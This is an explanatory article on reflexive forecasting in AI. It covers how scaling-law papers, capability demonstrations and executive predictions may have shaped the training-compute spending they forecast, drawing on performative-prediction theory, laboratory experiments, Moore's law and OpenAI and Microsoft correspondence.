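# Reflexivity in AI forecasting: how scaling predictions and demonstrations influenced the spending they predicted

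## What it means for a forecast to affect the spending it forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress usually include a forecast of spending, because developers have built the most capable AI systems with very large and expensive training runs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, was drafting a model of when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world like that of the Industrial Revolution. She entered $1 billion as the cost of the largest training run of 2025. Also in 2020, the cloud company Lambda put the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 at a little over $4.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). Cotra told Filan (2021) that she relied mainly on a paper OpenAI researchers had released in January 2020 for the link between a model's size and its performance. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper,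 went on to run Anthropic and to help decide what that company spends on training. Cotra, who had commented on drafts of the paper, was looking at the same graphs as one of the people whose spending decisions she had to forecast.

A prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating if less likely. For example, a radio warning of a jam on the coast road is self-defeating if it sends enough drivers inland to keep the coast road clear. For AI, the question is whether published claims about future systems changed the spending those systems depended on.

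### Compute, money and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. The developer pays for them, so

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar.

If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, a $100 million run has 10^26 FLOP and a $1 billion run has 10^27, ten times as much. Cheaper hardware could supply the same tenfold increase, but if the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra roughly assumed, that would take a little over eight years, while a board can approve a tenfold budget increase in one meeting. Over a forecast of five or ten years, then, spending can change much faster than hardware prices, and it is also the factor that depends most directly on what people believe.

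Spending here means the dollars spent on one training run, and willingness to spend is the most a developer would pay for that run's compute. Capital expenditure, or capex, is instead a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. One data center can host many training runs and also run finished models for customers, so capex may double while the largest training run stays the same size.

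A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that Cotra used, trained language models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. When compute is the only limit and the developer divides it well between a larger model and more data, their formula is

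L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), C is the training compute and C_c is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. At constant prices, each tenfold increase in spending therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Kaplan and colleagues noted the diminishing returns, and they expected the curve to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. Many later versions add a floor to the formula, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical fits, whose slope can differ from one experimental setting to another. The 2020 paper still ended on a confident note: the results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better".

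A forecast that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will exist by a certain year is reflexive, because its readers can make it come true. The scaling law itself is not reflexive, because it predicts only the loss such a model would reach if it were trained, and that loss is the same whether or not anyone has read the paper.

A scaling law also doesn't determine whether its readers will spend more or less. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described this research as predicting how much progress extra investment will bring, and gave an example from AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65 to about 75 percent. A billion dollars would apparently raise it to only 80 percent, and a trillion to only 90. Investors may see dependable improvement in these figures, or a poor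 return on the extra $900 million needed to reach a billion. CSET emphasized the poor return, though it allowed that even small gains might justify the cost.

### Spending as an input

A Monte Carlo model runs many times with inputs drawn from stated ranges and produces a range of results. An input is exogenous when the modeler sets it and nothing in the model can change it. It is endogenous when it responds to other things in the model, such as AI capability.

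Modelers have generally treated spending as exogenous. In a visual summary of Cotra's framework by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the affordability of compute depends on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, each projected separately. Epoch AI also started from historical investment trends when it projected how many models would exceed given levels of training compute by 2030. In projections of this kind, spending in 2028 is the same however capable the systems of 2027 turn out to be.

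Cotra did not think spending was really independent of what the money could buy. When Filan suggested that the amount people would pay must depend on this, she replied that her figures were conditional on people believing they had a good shot at "some crazy AI system". To improve the estimate, she would model how much a firm could hope to earn from a transformative system, how much it could borrow, and how much revenue the industry was returning to its investors. The spending path therefore assumed this belief, and the model did not include anything that could create or remove it.

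### The loop

A forecast can affect the spending it forecasts through a feedback loop, in which each step can fail separately. A researcher publishes a claim, or a company gives a capability demonstration, showing publicly or privately what an AI system can do. This changes the beliefs of people who control money, and they supply capital. The developer uses the capital to buy compute, which yields a better model. The better model then prompts new claims and demonstrations.

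Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all adopted a strategy guided by scaling laws and believed that the same kind of model would keep improving as it grew. This is evidence that they held the belief, but it doesn't show whether a published claim led them to it. Anthropic's Amodei had guided the research behind the 2020 paper, so he almost certainly knew the results before they were published. If publication had an effect, it was through people who had not already seen the results, such as outside investors, boards and rival laboratories.

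*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models how beliefs can lead to capital investment. In the model, AI capital shifts income toward its owners, who save a large share of it. Their saving lowers the interest rate over time, which makes still more capital worth holding, and the economy can end up in a self-sustaining state with much more AI capital than before. But an economy that starts with little capital does not reach that state if investors price assets rationally. It needs a period of overvaluation, in which investors perceive high returns, valuations rise and investment accelerates. The capital built during that period can outlast the mispricing. An earlier version placed more emphasis on fragility, with high valuations that persist only while beliefs stay coordinated and a loss of confidence that can bring about its own crash. Both versions are theoretical. They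 show that beliefs could affect investment in this way, but they do not address whether a published forecast, a product or a rising share price produced those beliefs.

Developers also take time to spend the capital they raise on compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. On those figures, the commitments are about six times the cash, so the company must expect to earn or raise most of the difference. Expectations therefore affect spending both when investors supply the money and when the developer signs for more compute than it can yet pay for.

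More compute should then lower the loss, if the scaling law still holds at the new size. Kaplan and colleagues left open how much a lower loss would improve performance on tasks people care about, which is what an investor wants to know.

New claims complete the feedback loop, and some come from the people doing the spending. In August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", as Fortune reported. A chief executive who forecasts training costs is partly describing his own plans, so his forecast can prove right without persuading anyone.

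### Publication, demonstration and revenue

People who say that AI hype "funds itself" tend to run together effects with quite different causes.

A forecast has a publication effect if spending would have been different had the forecast not been published, even with every AI system and test result the same. The size of the effect, k, is the change in spending for each unit change in the published forecast. If raising a published spending forecast by $100 million raises spending by $20 million, k is 0.2. A forecaster who knew k could look for a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains correct after it is published. Even a sober, well-founded forecast is reflexive if people act on it.

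The people who set budgets must also hear of the forecast, directly or at second hand. When Cotra (2020) released her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share it widely. She had written it largely to guide Open Philanthropy's grants, including how much to give to work on AI risk, and not to influence spending on training runs. Any early effect on that spending was probably small and indirect. A scaling-law paper from inside a laboratory, or a chief executive's remark to investors, could reach the people who set training budgets much more directly.

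A demonstration can affect spending by giving investors evidence of what a system can do. An investor who watches GPT-3 write a passable essay may fund its successor without ever having read a forecast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors who proceed in steps because returns are uncertain. They fund a larger system, deploy products to gauge the returns, and only then decide about the next increase. In that account, progress drives spending without any need for a published prediction.

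Revenue from working products can pay for compute even if nobody's beliefs about the distant future change, and the share it can cover can shift quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, so revenue could have covered at most half the bill. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion and the compute bill was $8.95 billion, but other costs still left an operating loss of $693 million. The company could earn that revenue only because investors had paid for compute when sales did not cover it.

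All of these effects make spending endogenous, but only the publication effect is reflexive in the strict sense. The feedback strength, b, measures how much spending responds to AI progress, whether through demonstrations or revenue. It is the number of orders of magnitude by which spending changes when AI progress changes by one order of magnitude. If b is 0.5, tenfold progress multiplies spending by about 3.2. Some models instead use a wake-up threshold, a level of AI capability at which investors begin to spend much faster. A modeler needs b, or something like it, even if k is zero and no investor has ever read a forecast.

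In practice the effects occur together. The 2020 scaling-law paper contained measurements, which are evidence, and an extrapolation beyond them, which is a forecast. A strong sales quarter pays for chips and also persuades investors. An estimate of b from past data will also include any publication effect that accompanied progress, because bolder forecasts came with better models.

### The common-cause problem

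The main alternative to a publication effect is a common cause. Suppose AI systems were improving with scale. Forecasters and developers who noticed would respond separately, the forecasters by predicting larger training runs and the developers by paying for them. Forecasts and spending would rise together, and the forecasts might well come first, since writing a report takes less time than building a data center. Yet spending would have been the same if the forecasters had published nothing.

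The ideal way to separate a forecast's influence from a common cause would be to watch a developer set its budget twice with the same AI systems in the world, once with the forecast published and once without it. Laboratory experiments come closest to this because the experimenter chooses which forecast participants see. They can show under what conditions people move toward or away from a published number, but the participants play for small stakes, so the results don't provide a value of k for a billion-dollar training run.

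Documents and testimony are evidence about the actual decisions. A memo citing a scaling law shortly before a large purchase would show that the claim reached the buyer and was part of the argument for buying, but not what the buyer would have done without it. People raising money also have reason to present their plans as the consequence of a law of nature.

Underlying AI progress changes little between one day's market close and the next, so a sharp move in share prices just after an announcement suggests that the announcement caused it. Most announcements, however, combine a new system with a claim about the future, so the reaction to a forecast published without a new system is better evidence of a forecast's effect. Share prices are also only indirect evidence of spending.

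Spending records can count strongly against the claim that forecasts raised spending if budgets rose before the forecasts appeared, or rose just as fast at companies that ignored them. Budgets that rose after the forecasts are weaker evidence for the claim, since something else could have caused both. Spending may also match a published figure because the forecast influenced the spenders, because the forecaster knew their plans, or because the forecaster read the same evidence correctly. If spending differs widely from the figure, it did not simply follow the forecast, though the forecast may still have increased it.

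## Theory and laboratory experiments on forecasts that change their own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never make economic forecasting reliable, because a forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with his argument. Much of the later theory is a reply to his argument, showing when a published forecast can be correct despite its own effects.

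### The bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its best-known name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a fictional bank in 1932. The Last National Bank was flourishing and held plenty of liquid assets until a rumor spread that it was insolvent. Depositors lined up to withdraw their savings, the lines alarmed other depositors, and the withdrawals ruined the bank within two days.

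Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The belief has to be false at the start, because a bank that was already about to fail would have failed without a rumor that it was failing. Merton noted that a false prophet will cite the bank's failure as proof that he was right. A reflexive prediction needn't start out false. Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to behave in a way that makes it false, only in a footnote.

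Merton applied the idea mainly to race relations, where he could test the direction of cause. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that exclusion had left many of these workers with little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. As evidence, he pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

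Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can influence. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define reflexive predictions more precisely. He counted a prediction as reflexive only if people believed it and acted on it, and if spreading it differently would have changed whether it was true. This test can miss changes in amount. Suppose an analyst predicts that a company will spend more than $10 billion, and the company responds by raising its budget from $12 billion to $15 billion. The prediction would have come true anyway, but publishing it added $3 billion in spending. The publication effect k measures changes of this sort.

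### When a published forecast can still be correct

Morgenstern's argument suggests that each time a forecaster adjusts for the public's reaction, the new forecast will provoke another reaction, without end. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, showed that a forecast can allow for the public's reaction and still be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to price forecasts. Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

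Their argument starts from a response function R, which gives the outcome y that follows when a forecaster publishes F:

y = R(F).

A published forecast F is correct if F = R(F), which makes F a fixed point of R. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 1, as a share of the vote does. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the gap R(F) − F is at least zero when F = 0 and at most zero when F = 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

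Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social prediction is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else hears. The economist John Muth built on their proof and Simon's in 1961, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). His theory of rational expectations assumes that people's forecasts agree, on average, with the economic model's own predictions.

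The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she must know R, including how far people will believe her. She may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

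Other critics doubt that R is continuous. Suppose a company wants to surprise its rivals and will build a data center only if the published probability that it will do so is below one half. It would build after a forecast of 0.4 but not after one of 0.6, so no published probability is right. This problem matters less for total spending, which changes more smoothly with the forecast because it combines the decisions of many companies with different thresholds.

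Forecasts can still be right on average despite a jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find such forecasts if the outcome is bounded and she may choose her forecasts partly at random. In the data-center example, she could toss a coin each time to decide whether to publish 0.49 or 0.5. The company would build about half the time, close to the average forecast, but nobody reading "about one half" would learn whether it was going to build. Perdomo shows that, more generally, forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of their variation.

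### The fixed point in numbers

For spending, the simplest response function is a straight line:

S = A + kF.

Suppose spending is S = A + kF, where F is the published forecast of spending, A is the part of spending that doesn't respond to the forecast, and k is the publication effect, or how much spending rises for each dollar forecast. If A is $200 billion and k is 0.5, a forecaster who estimates A correctly and publishes it as her forecast will see spending of 200 + 0.5 × 200 = $300 billion. Her forecast looks too low, even though her estimate of A was correct. If she publishes $300 billion instead, spending rises to $350 billion.

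To find the forecast that confirms itself, set S equal to F and solve:

F = A + kF, so F = A / (1 − k).

With these numbers, the answer is 200 / 0.5 = $400 billion. If she publishes that forecast, spending is 200 + 0.5 × 400 = $400 billion, and her error is zero. Half of the spending is a response to her forecast, but comparing the forecast with actual spending shows only that she was accurate.

If k is −0.5, a higher forecast discourages spending. Publishing a forecast of $200 billion leads to $100 billion of spending, and the self-confirming forecast is 200 / 1.5, or about $133 billion. An accurate public forecast is therefore possible even when forecasts have a self-defeating effect, contrary to what Morgenstern feared.

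| k | Spending if the forecaster publishes $200bn | Self-confirming forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $100bn | $133bn |
| 0 | $200bn | $200bn |
| 0.5 | $300bn | $400bn |
| 0.8 | $360bn | $1,000bn |
| 0.9 | $380bn | $2,000bn |
| 0.95 | $390bn | $4,000bn |

As k approaches 1, the self-confirming forecast grows without limit, even though A stays the same. At k = 1, no self-confirming forecast exists, because spending always exceeds the forecast by $200 billion. Above 1, each upward revision raises spending by more than the revision, so no positive forecast can match the spending it produces. Spending can't follow the straight line indefinitely, because investors have limited capital and suppliers have limited chips and electricity. The curve then flattens, and a self-confirming forecast exists somewhere near those limits.

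Small errors in k also matter much more when k is large. If k is between 0.45 and 0.55, the self-confirming forecast is between about $364 billion and $444 billion. If k is between 0.85 and 0.95, the forecast is between about $1.3 trillion and $4 trillion.

### Repeated forecasts

Forecasters usually publish a figure, see what happens and revise it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyzed this process for machine-learning models that affect the people they make predictions about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, so that each model brings about its own distribution of outcomes. This gives two different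 senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected error on the data that the first model brought about.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is then 0.7 + 0.2θ. The two are equal when θ is 0.25, so the stable forecast is 0.75. But the forecaster can reduce the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 by announcing 0.83. That forecast is too high, since the true chance rises only to about 0.77, but the error falls because the coin has become more predictable. Scoring rules that normally reward honest probabilities can therefore reward dishonest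 ones if the forecast affects the event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the same problem.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a forecaster to succeed, which they call learning and steering. A forecaster learns by fitting predictions to the world as it is, and steers by pushing the world toward an outcome that is easier to predict. An outside analyst has little power to steer AI spending, but a chief executive who forecasts his company's budget can steer by approving it.

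Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods of finding a stable model lead to the one with the largest error, when each model is tested on the data that results from its own use.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated revision reaches a stable model. At each round, the developer refits the model to the data that the last version brought about. The process converges to a single stable point if

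ε < γ / β,

where ε is the most that the distribution can shift for each unit change in θ, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error function curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error when S = A + kF, the ratio γ / β is 1 and ε is the size of k, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1.

In the spending example, a forecaster who always publishes the last round's spending multiplies her distance from the fixed point by k each time. With k = 0.5 and A = $200 billion, a first forecast of $200 billion is followed by 300, 350 and 375, approaching 400. With k = −0.5, the forecasts are 200, 100, 150 and 125, on alternate sides of 133. With k = −1, they alternate between 200 and 0 forever, although a forecast of 100 would have been right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes methods that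 improve convergence by using several earlier rounds. When k = −1, averaging the last forecast and the last outcome gives the correct forecast of 100.

Convergence can also be too slow to be very useful. With k = 0.9, a forecaster who starts at $200 billion needs 43 rounds to come within 1 percent of $2 trillion. If she publishes once a year, A will have changed many times before then.

The theorem also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic policy models shows why this assumption may fail for investors. Economists had fitted equations to past behavior and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the behavior had depended on the policies people then expected, so a new policy would change the equations. In the best-known application, a government can't rely on inflation to reduce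 unemployment just because the two moved in opposite directions in the past, since workers who come to expect inflation will ask for higher wages. Similarly, investors who lost money by following bold AI forecasts would probably discount the next one, and an estimate of k from the earlier years would then be too high.

### Investors who gain by moving together

A linear response function crosses the line of correct forecasts only once, but one with another shape can cross it several times. Suppose ten investors can each put $10 billion into a network of data centers and power plants that will work only if total investment reaches at least $60 billion. Each investor makes a profit if it does and loses money if it doesn't. If everyone expects the others to invest, all ten do, and spending is $100 billion. If everyone expects the others to stay out, nobody invests. A forecast of either $100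 billion or zero will therefore come true if the investors believe it.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" (Merton's depositors, for example) and people who do the opposite "hermits" (drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam). In Palacio-Vera's model, when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, there can be a correct public forecast even where there is no correct private one. This could happen with the ten investors, because there may be no fact about what they will do until someone gives them a reason to expect one result. A forecast they believe gives them that reason, so the forecaster mainly needs credibility.

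A forecast can coordinate investors even if it contains no information about the project. In the 1980s economists described "sunspot" equilibria, in which people coordinate on a signal unrelated to the economy only because each expects the others to respond to it. A confident prediction about AI could play the same role for investors who gain from acting together.

AI developers have reasons to behave in both ways. A company may build because it expects its rivals to build and fears falling behind. It may also hold back because if everyone builds, chips will cost more now and computing capacity may be cheap to rent later. The mix of motives affects whether k is positive or negative, and whether there is one self-confirming level of spending or several.

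The investor George Soros applied a related idea to asset markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that prices also change the underlying value that economists usually treat them as reflecting. When property prices rise, for example, banks lend more against the property, buyers use the loans to bid prices higher, and the banks become still more willing to lend. The process reverses when confidence fails. A technology company with a high share price can likewise raise money cheaply and build assets that partly justify the price, much as in Caballero's model of speculative growth. Soros's loop doesn't require anyone to publish a forecast. His evidence was mainly historical episodes and his own success as a trader, which don't measure how strong the loop is.

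### Experiments on markets and songs

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, tested in the laboratory whether people find the fixed point. They had described the design in a 2004 draft, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*. In Amsterdam, 78 participants predicted prices in 13 artificial markets of six people each, and the experimenters paid them according to their accuracy. In some markets the price fell when the average prediction rose, as it does when farmers who expect high prices grow too much. In the others the price rose with the average prediction, as it does when speculators who expect high prices buy. Kirchkamp, in his discussion of the experiment, gives the two rules:

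negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average prediction) + noise

positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average prediction) + noise.

Without noise, both rules have a fixed point of 60. Their slopes are equal in size, about −0.95 and 0.95, so in theory a forecaster who keeps publishing the last price will reach 60 equally slowly under either rule. In the experiment, prices converged quickly to the equilibrium under negative feedback, but Heemeijer and colleagues found that large fluctuations and persistent departures from the fundamental price were likely under positive feedback.

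The size of the forecast errors suggests a reason. If the average prediction is 70, the price under negative feedback is about 50.5, and participants learn at once that they were wrong by almost 20. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, so they miss by only half a point and have little reason to change their predictions, even though the price is almost ten points above its fundamental value. If AI spending had a k near 1, forecasts could be nearly right every year and still be far from the level where spending would settle.

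The participants responded to prices and their own predictions, with no published forecast from an outside expert.

For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) set up an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Once the songs had a real popularity ranking, they inverted it for some of the later participants, so that the least popular song appeared to have the most downloads and the most popular song the fewest. For most songs the false ranking was self-fulfilling, as songs that only looked popular became so. But the market as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the very best songs became popular again.

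Salganik and Watts found that the deception also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and led participants to download fewer songs overall. Their earlier experiment, *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, had 14,341 participants and used true download counts. When the counts had more influence on people's choices, success became more unequal and less predictable, although the best songs still rarely did badly.

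Quality limited the effect because listeners could judge a song for themselves in a few minutes, and its popularity didn't change how it sounded. Investors in AI can't judge a future model so easily, and their money helps determine how good it will be because the developer spends it on compute. Quality may therefore correct false beliefs more slowly in AI than in the music market. But an investor about to commit billions has more reason to check a claim first than a listener has before downloading a song.

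### Moore's law as a planning target

The computer-chip industry is an industrial-scale precedent. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed the advances manufacturers would need to keep up with the predicted pace, and when they would need them.

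The roadmaps are the best evidence that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, materials and design software from different companies to be ready at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it is ready years early and loses customers if it is late. The suppliers all gain from working to a common date, as the investors in an assurance game do, and a widely believed forecast provides one. Moore came to describe his law as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve.

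There is also good evidence that the forecast's influence was limited. The doubling began before Moore published his forecast, so publishing it can't have started the trend. For decades, smaller transistors were both cheaper and faster, so companies had a reason to shrink them even without a forecast. Moore also revised the predicted pace to fit what the industry was achieving, so the industry's progress influenced the forecast as well as being influenced by it. When the engineering became harder, belief in the target wasn't enough to maintain the pace. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the company's interval was closer to two and a half years than to two.

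Moore's law probably affected the timing and coordination of chip improvements more than whether chips improved at all. How much more is hard to say, because there was no chip industry without Moore's law for comparison. The comparison with AI spending is also imperfect. A spending forecast is easier to turn into fact than a forecast of engineering progress, because a board can raise spending simply by approving a larger budget.

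### The sign and size of k for AI spending

Neither the theory nor the experiments give a value of k for AI, because the equations leave k unspecified and the experimenters chose it for their laboratory markets. Even its sign depends on who reads the forecast and how they interpret it. A prediction that rivals will spend $400 billion could lead one company to match them and another to wait for cheaper capacity. A prediction of very capable systems could attract investors and prompt governments to restrict training, which would reduce spending.

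There may also be no single k, because capability forecasts and spending forecasts have different units and different readers. The effect can also vary over time, because investors learn which forecasters to trust.

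## What documents and testimony say moved the money

The best evidence of why a company bought a particular amount of compute is what its managers wrote to one another before the purchase. Some of this correspondence became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google and through Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor.

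A private email is strongest as evidence when its writer had a say in the decision, wrote before the investment was made, and named a demonstration or forecast as the reason. A fundraising pitch shows only what the people raising money expected to persuade investors. An interview given years later is weaker evidence than an email from the time, because the speaker knows how the investment turned out.

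### A billion-dollar announcement

In late 2015 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, a nonprofit they were about to launch. Elon Musk emailed them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes the email and reports that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

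Musk chose the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's announcement for its effect on readers. The nonprofit received roughly $135 million, more than the $100 million originally planned but less than a seventh of the announced amount. Nobody can say how much it would have raised by announcing $100 million. Four years after the announcement, Fortune (2019) was still reporting a commitment of at least $1 billion.

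The motive of OpenAI's founders had little to do with scaling. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Microsoft first supported OpenAI in 2016, with what Altman called a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case and found a slide deck in which Microsoft staff listed the benefits they expected. They hoped to be seen as leaders in AI, to draw attention to the new GPU service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and to attract developers. (GPUs are the chips on which developers train most AI systems.) These marketing goals don't depend on any view about how far AI would progress.

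### OpenAI's founders and the Dota demonstration, 2016–2018

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, came to see computing power as more important between 2016 and 2017. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of machines were worth having but less important. By June 2017 he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and was asking for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Between those dates, OpenAI had begun training a system to play the video game Dota 2. A single experiment now used thousands of processor cores, and adding more still improved the results. OpenAI (2024) released these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

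Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint. On July 12, Sutskever sent him a longer case for expanding from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million in capital expenditure and another $5–6 million to run. He expected to increase hardware spending exponentially every year, but thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, with less than $10 billion in hardware. After meeting Musk the following day, Brockman reported that Musk had "said do what we need to do" on GPUs.

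This is strong evidence that experimental results influenced a budget, since the people involved wrote down their reasons before spending the money. But the sum was under $20 million, and the donor was already inclined to pay. Sutskever also included forecasts in the email requesting the money, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the results. Some of the forecasts were far too optimistic, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

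He added that OpenAI's need for funds would grow in lockstep with the size of its results. Read literally, that implies a feedback strength b of about 1, but he was describing what OpenAI would need, not what investors would provide.

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's system beat top professional players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step and that "this is the triggering event". The win led to six weeks of negotiation over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The talks broke down over who would control the company and produced no new funding. In September, Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit.

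In July Musk had forwarded a *New York Times* article on the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018. Of all these emails, this exchange comes closest to showing that a published timeline affected spending plans, but the timeline was a government's target, and the founders had begun discussing a for-profit structure the week before.

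Microsoft's executives considered the same Dota project but turned it down, and OpenAI took the work to Google. Musk had pitched it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in June 2017, saying it would need 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs. Altman made a formal request in August, promising what he thought would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. According to Sherwood News, he was seeking discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, expected publicity from Musk and Altman to help Azure, but told Nadella that the cost ruled out the deal.

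Microsoft's executives still had doubts in January 2018. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as an interchangeable supplier of GPUs. Despite an impressive demonstration, a bold forecast and a famous sponsor, the executives judged the price too high. Their refusal is valuable evidence because histories of AI investment tend to leave refusals out.

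By his own account, Brockman had more success with private backers. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that he and Sutskever were able to convince reputable people that AGI could really happen within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. If so, telling people in person about a short timeline was helping to attract capital. But Brockman was trying to keep Musk from leaving, which gave him a reason to make the prospects sound good, and he reported only interest in investing. Some of these people did invest later. Scott testified that over dinner later that year he learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million from investors including Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a Microsoft director. It is not clear what persuaded Hoffman to invest.

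Musk himself later demanded far larger sums. In December 2018 he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", since it otherwise had no chance of staying relevant beside Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that its founders had realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars per year. The emails it released nine months later support a weaker claim. Sutskever's figure in July 2017 was less than $10 billion of hardware in total, and the annual figure appears in Musk's message of December 2018. The founders may have discussed larger sums in person, but OpenAI may also have dated a later conclusion too early in its 2024 account.

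### A public forecast of training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI's researchers attributed this growth mainly to people finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. They thought the trend could continue for several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists", so their forecast depended on continued willingness to spend.

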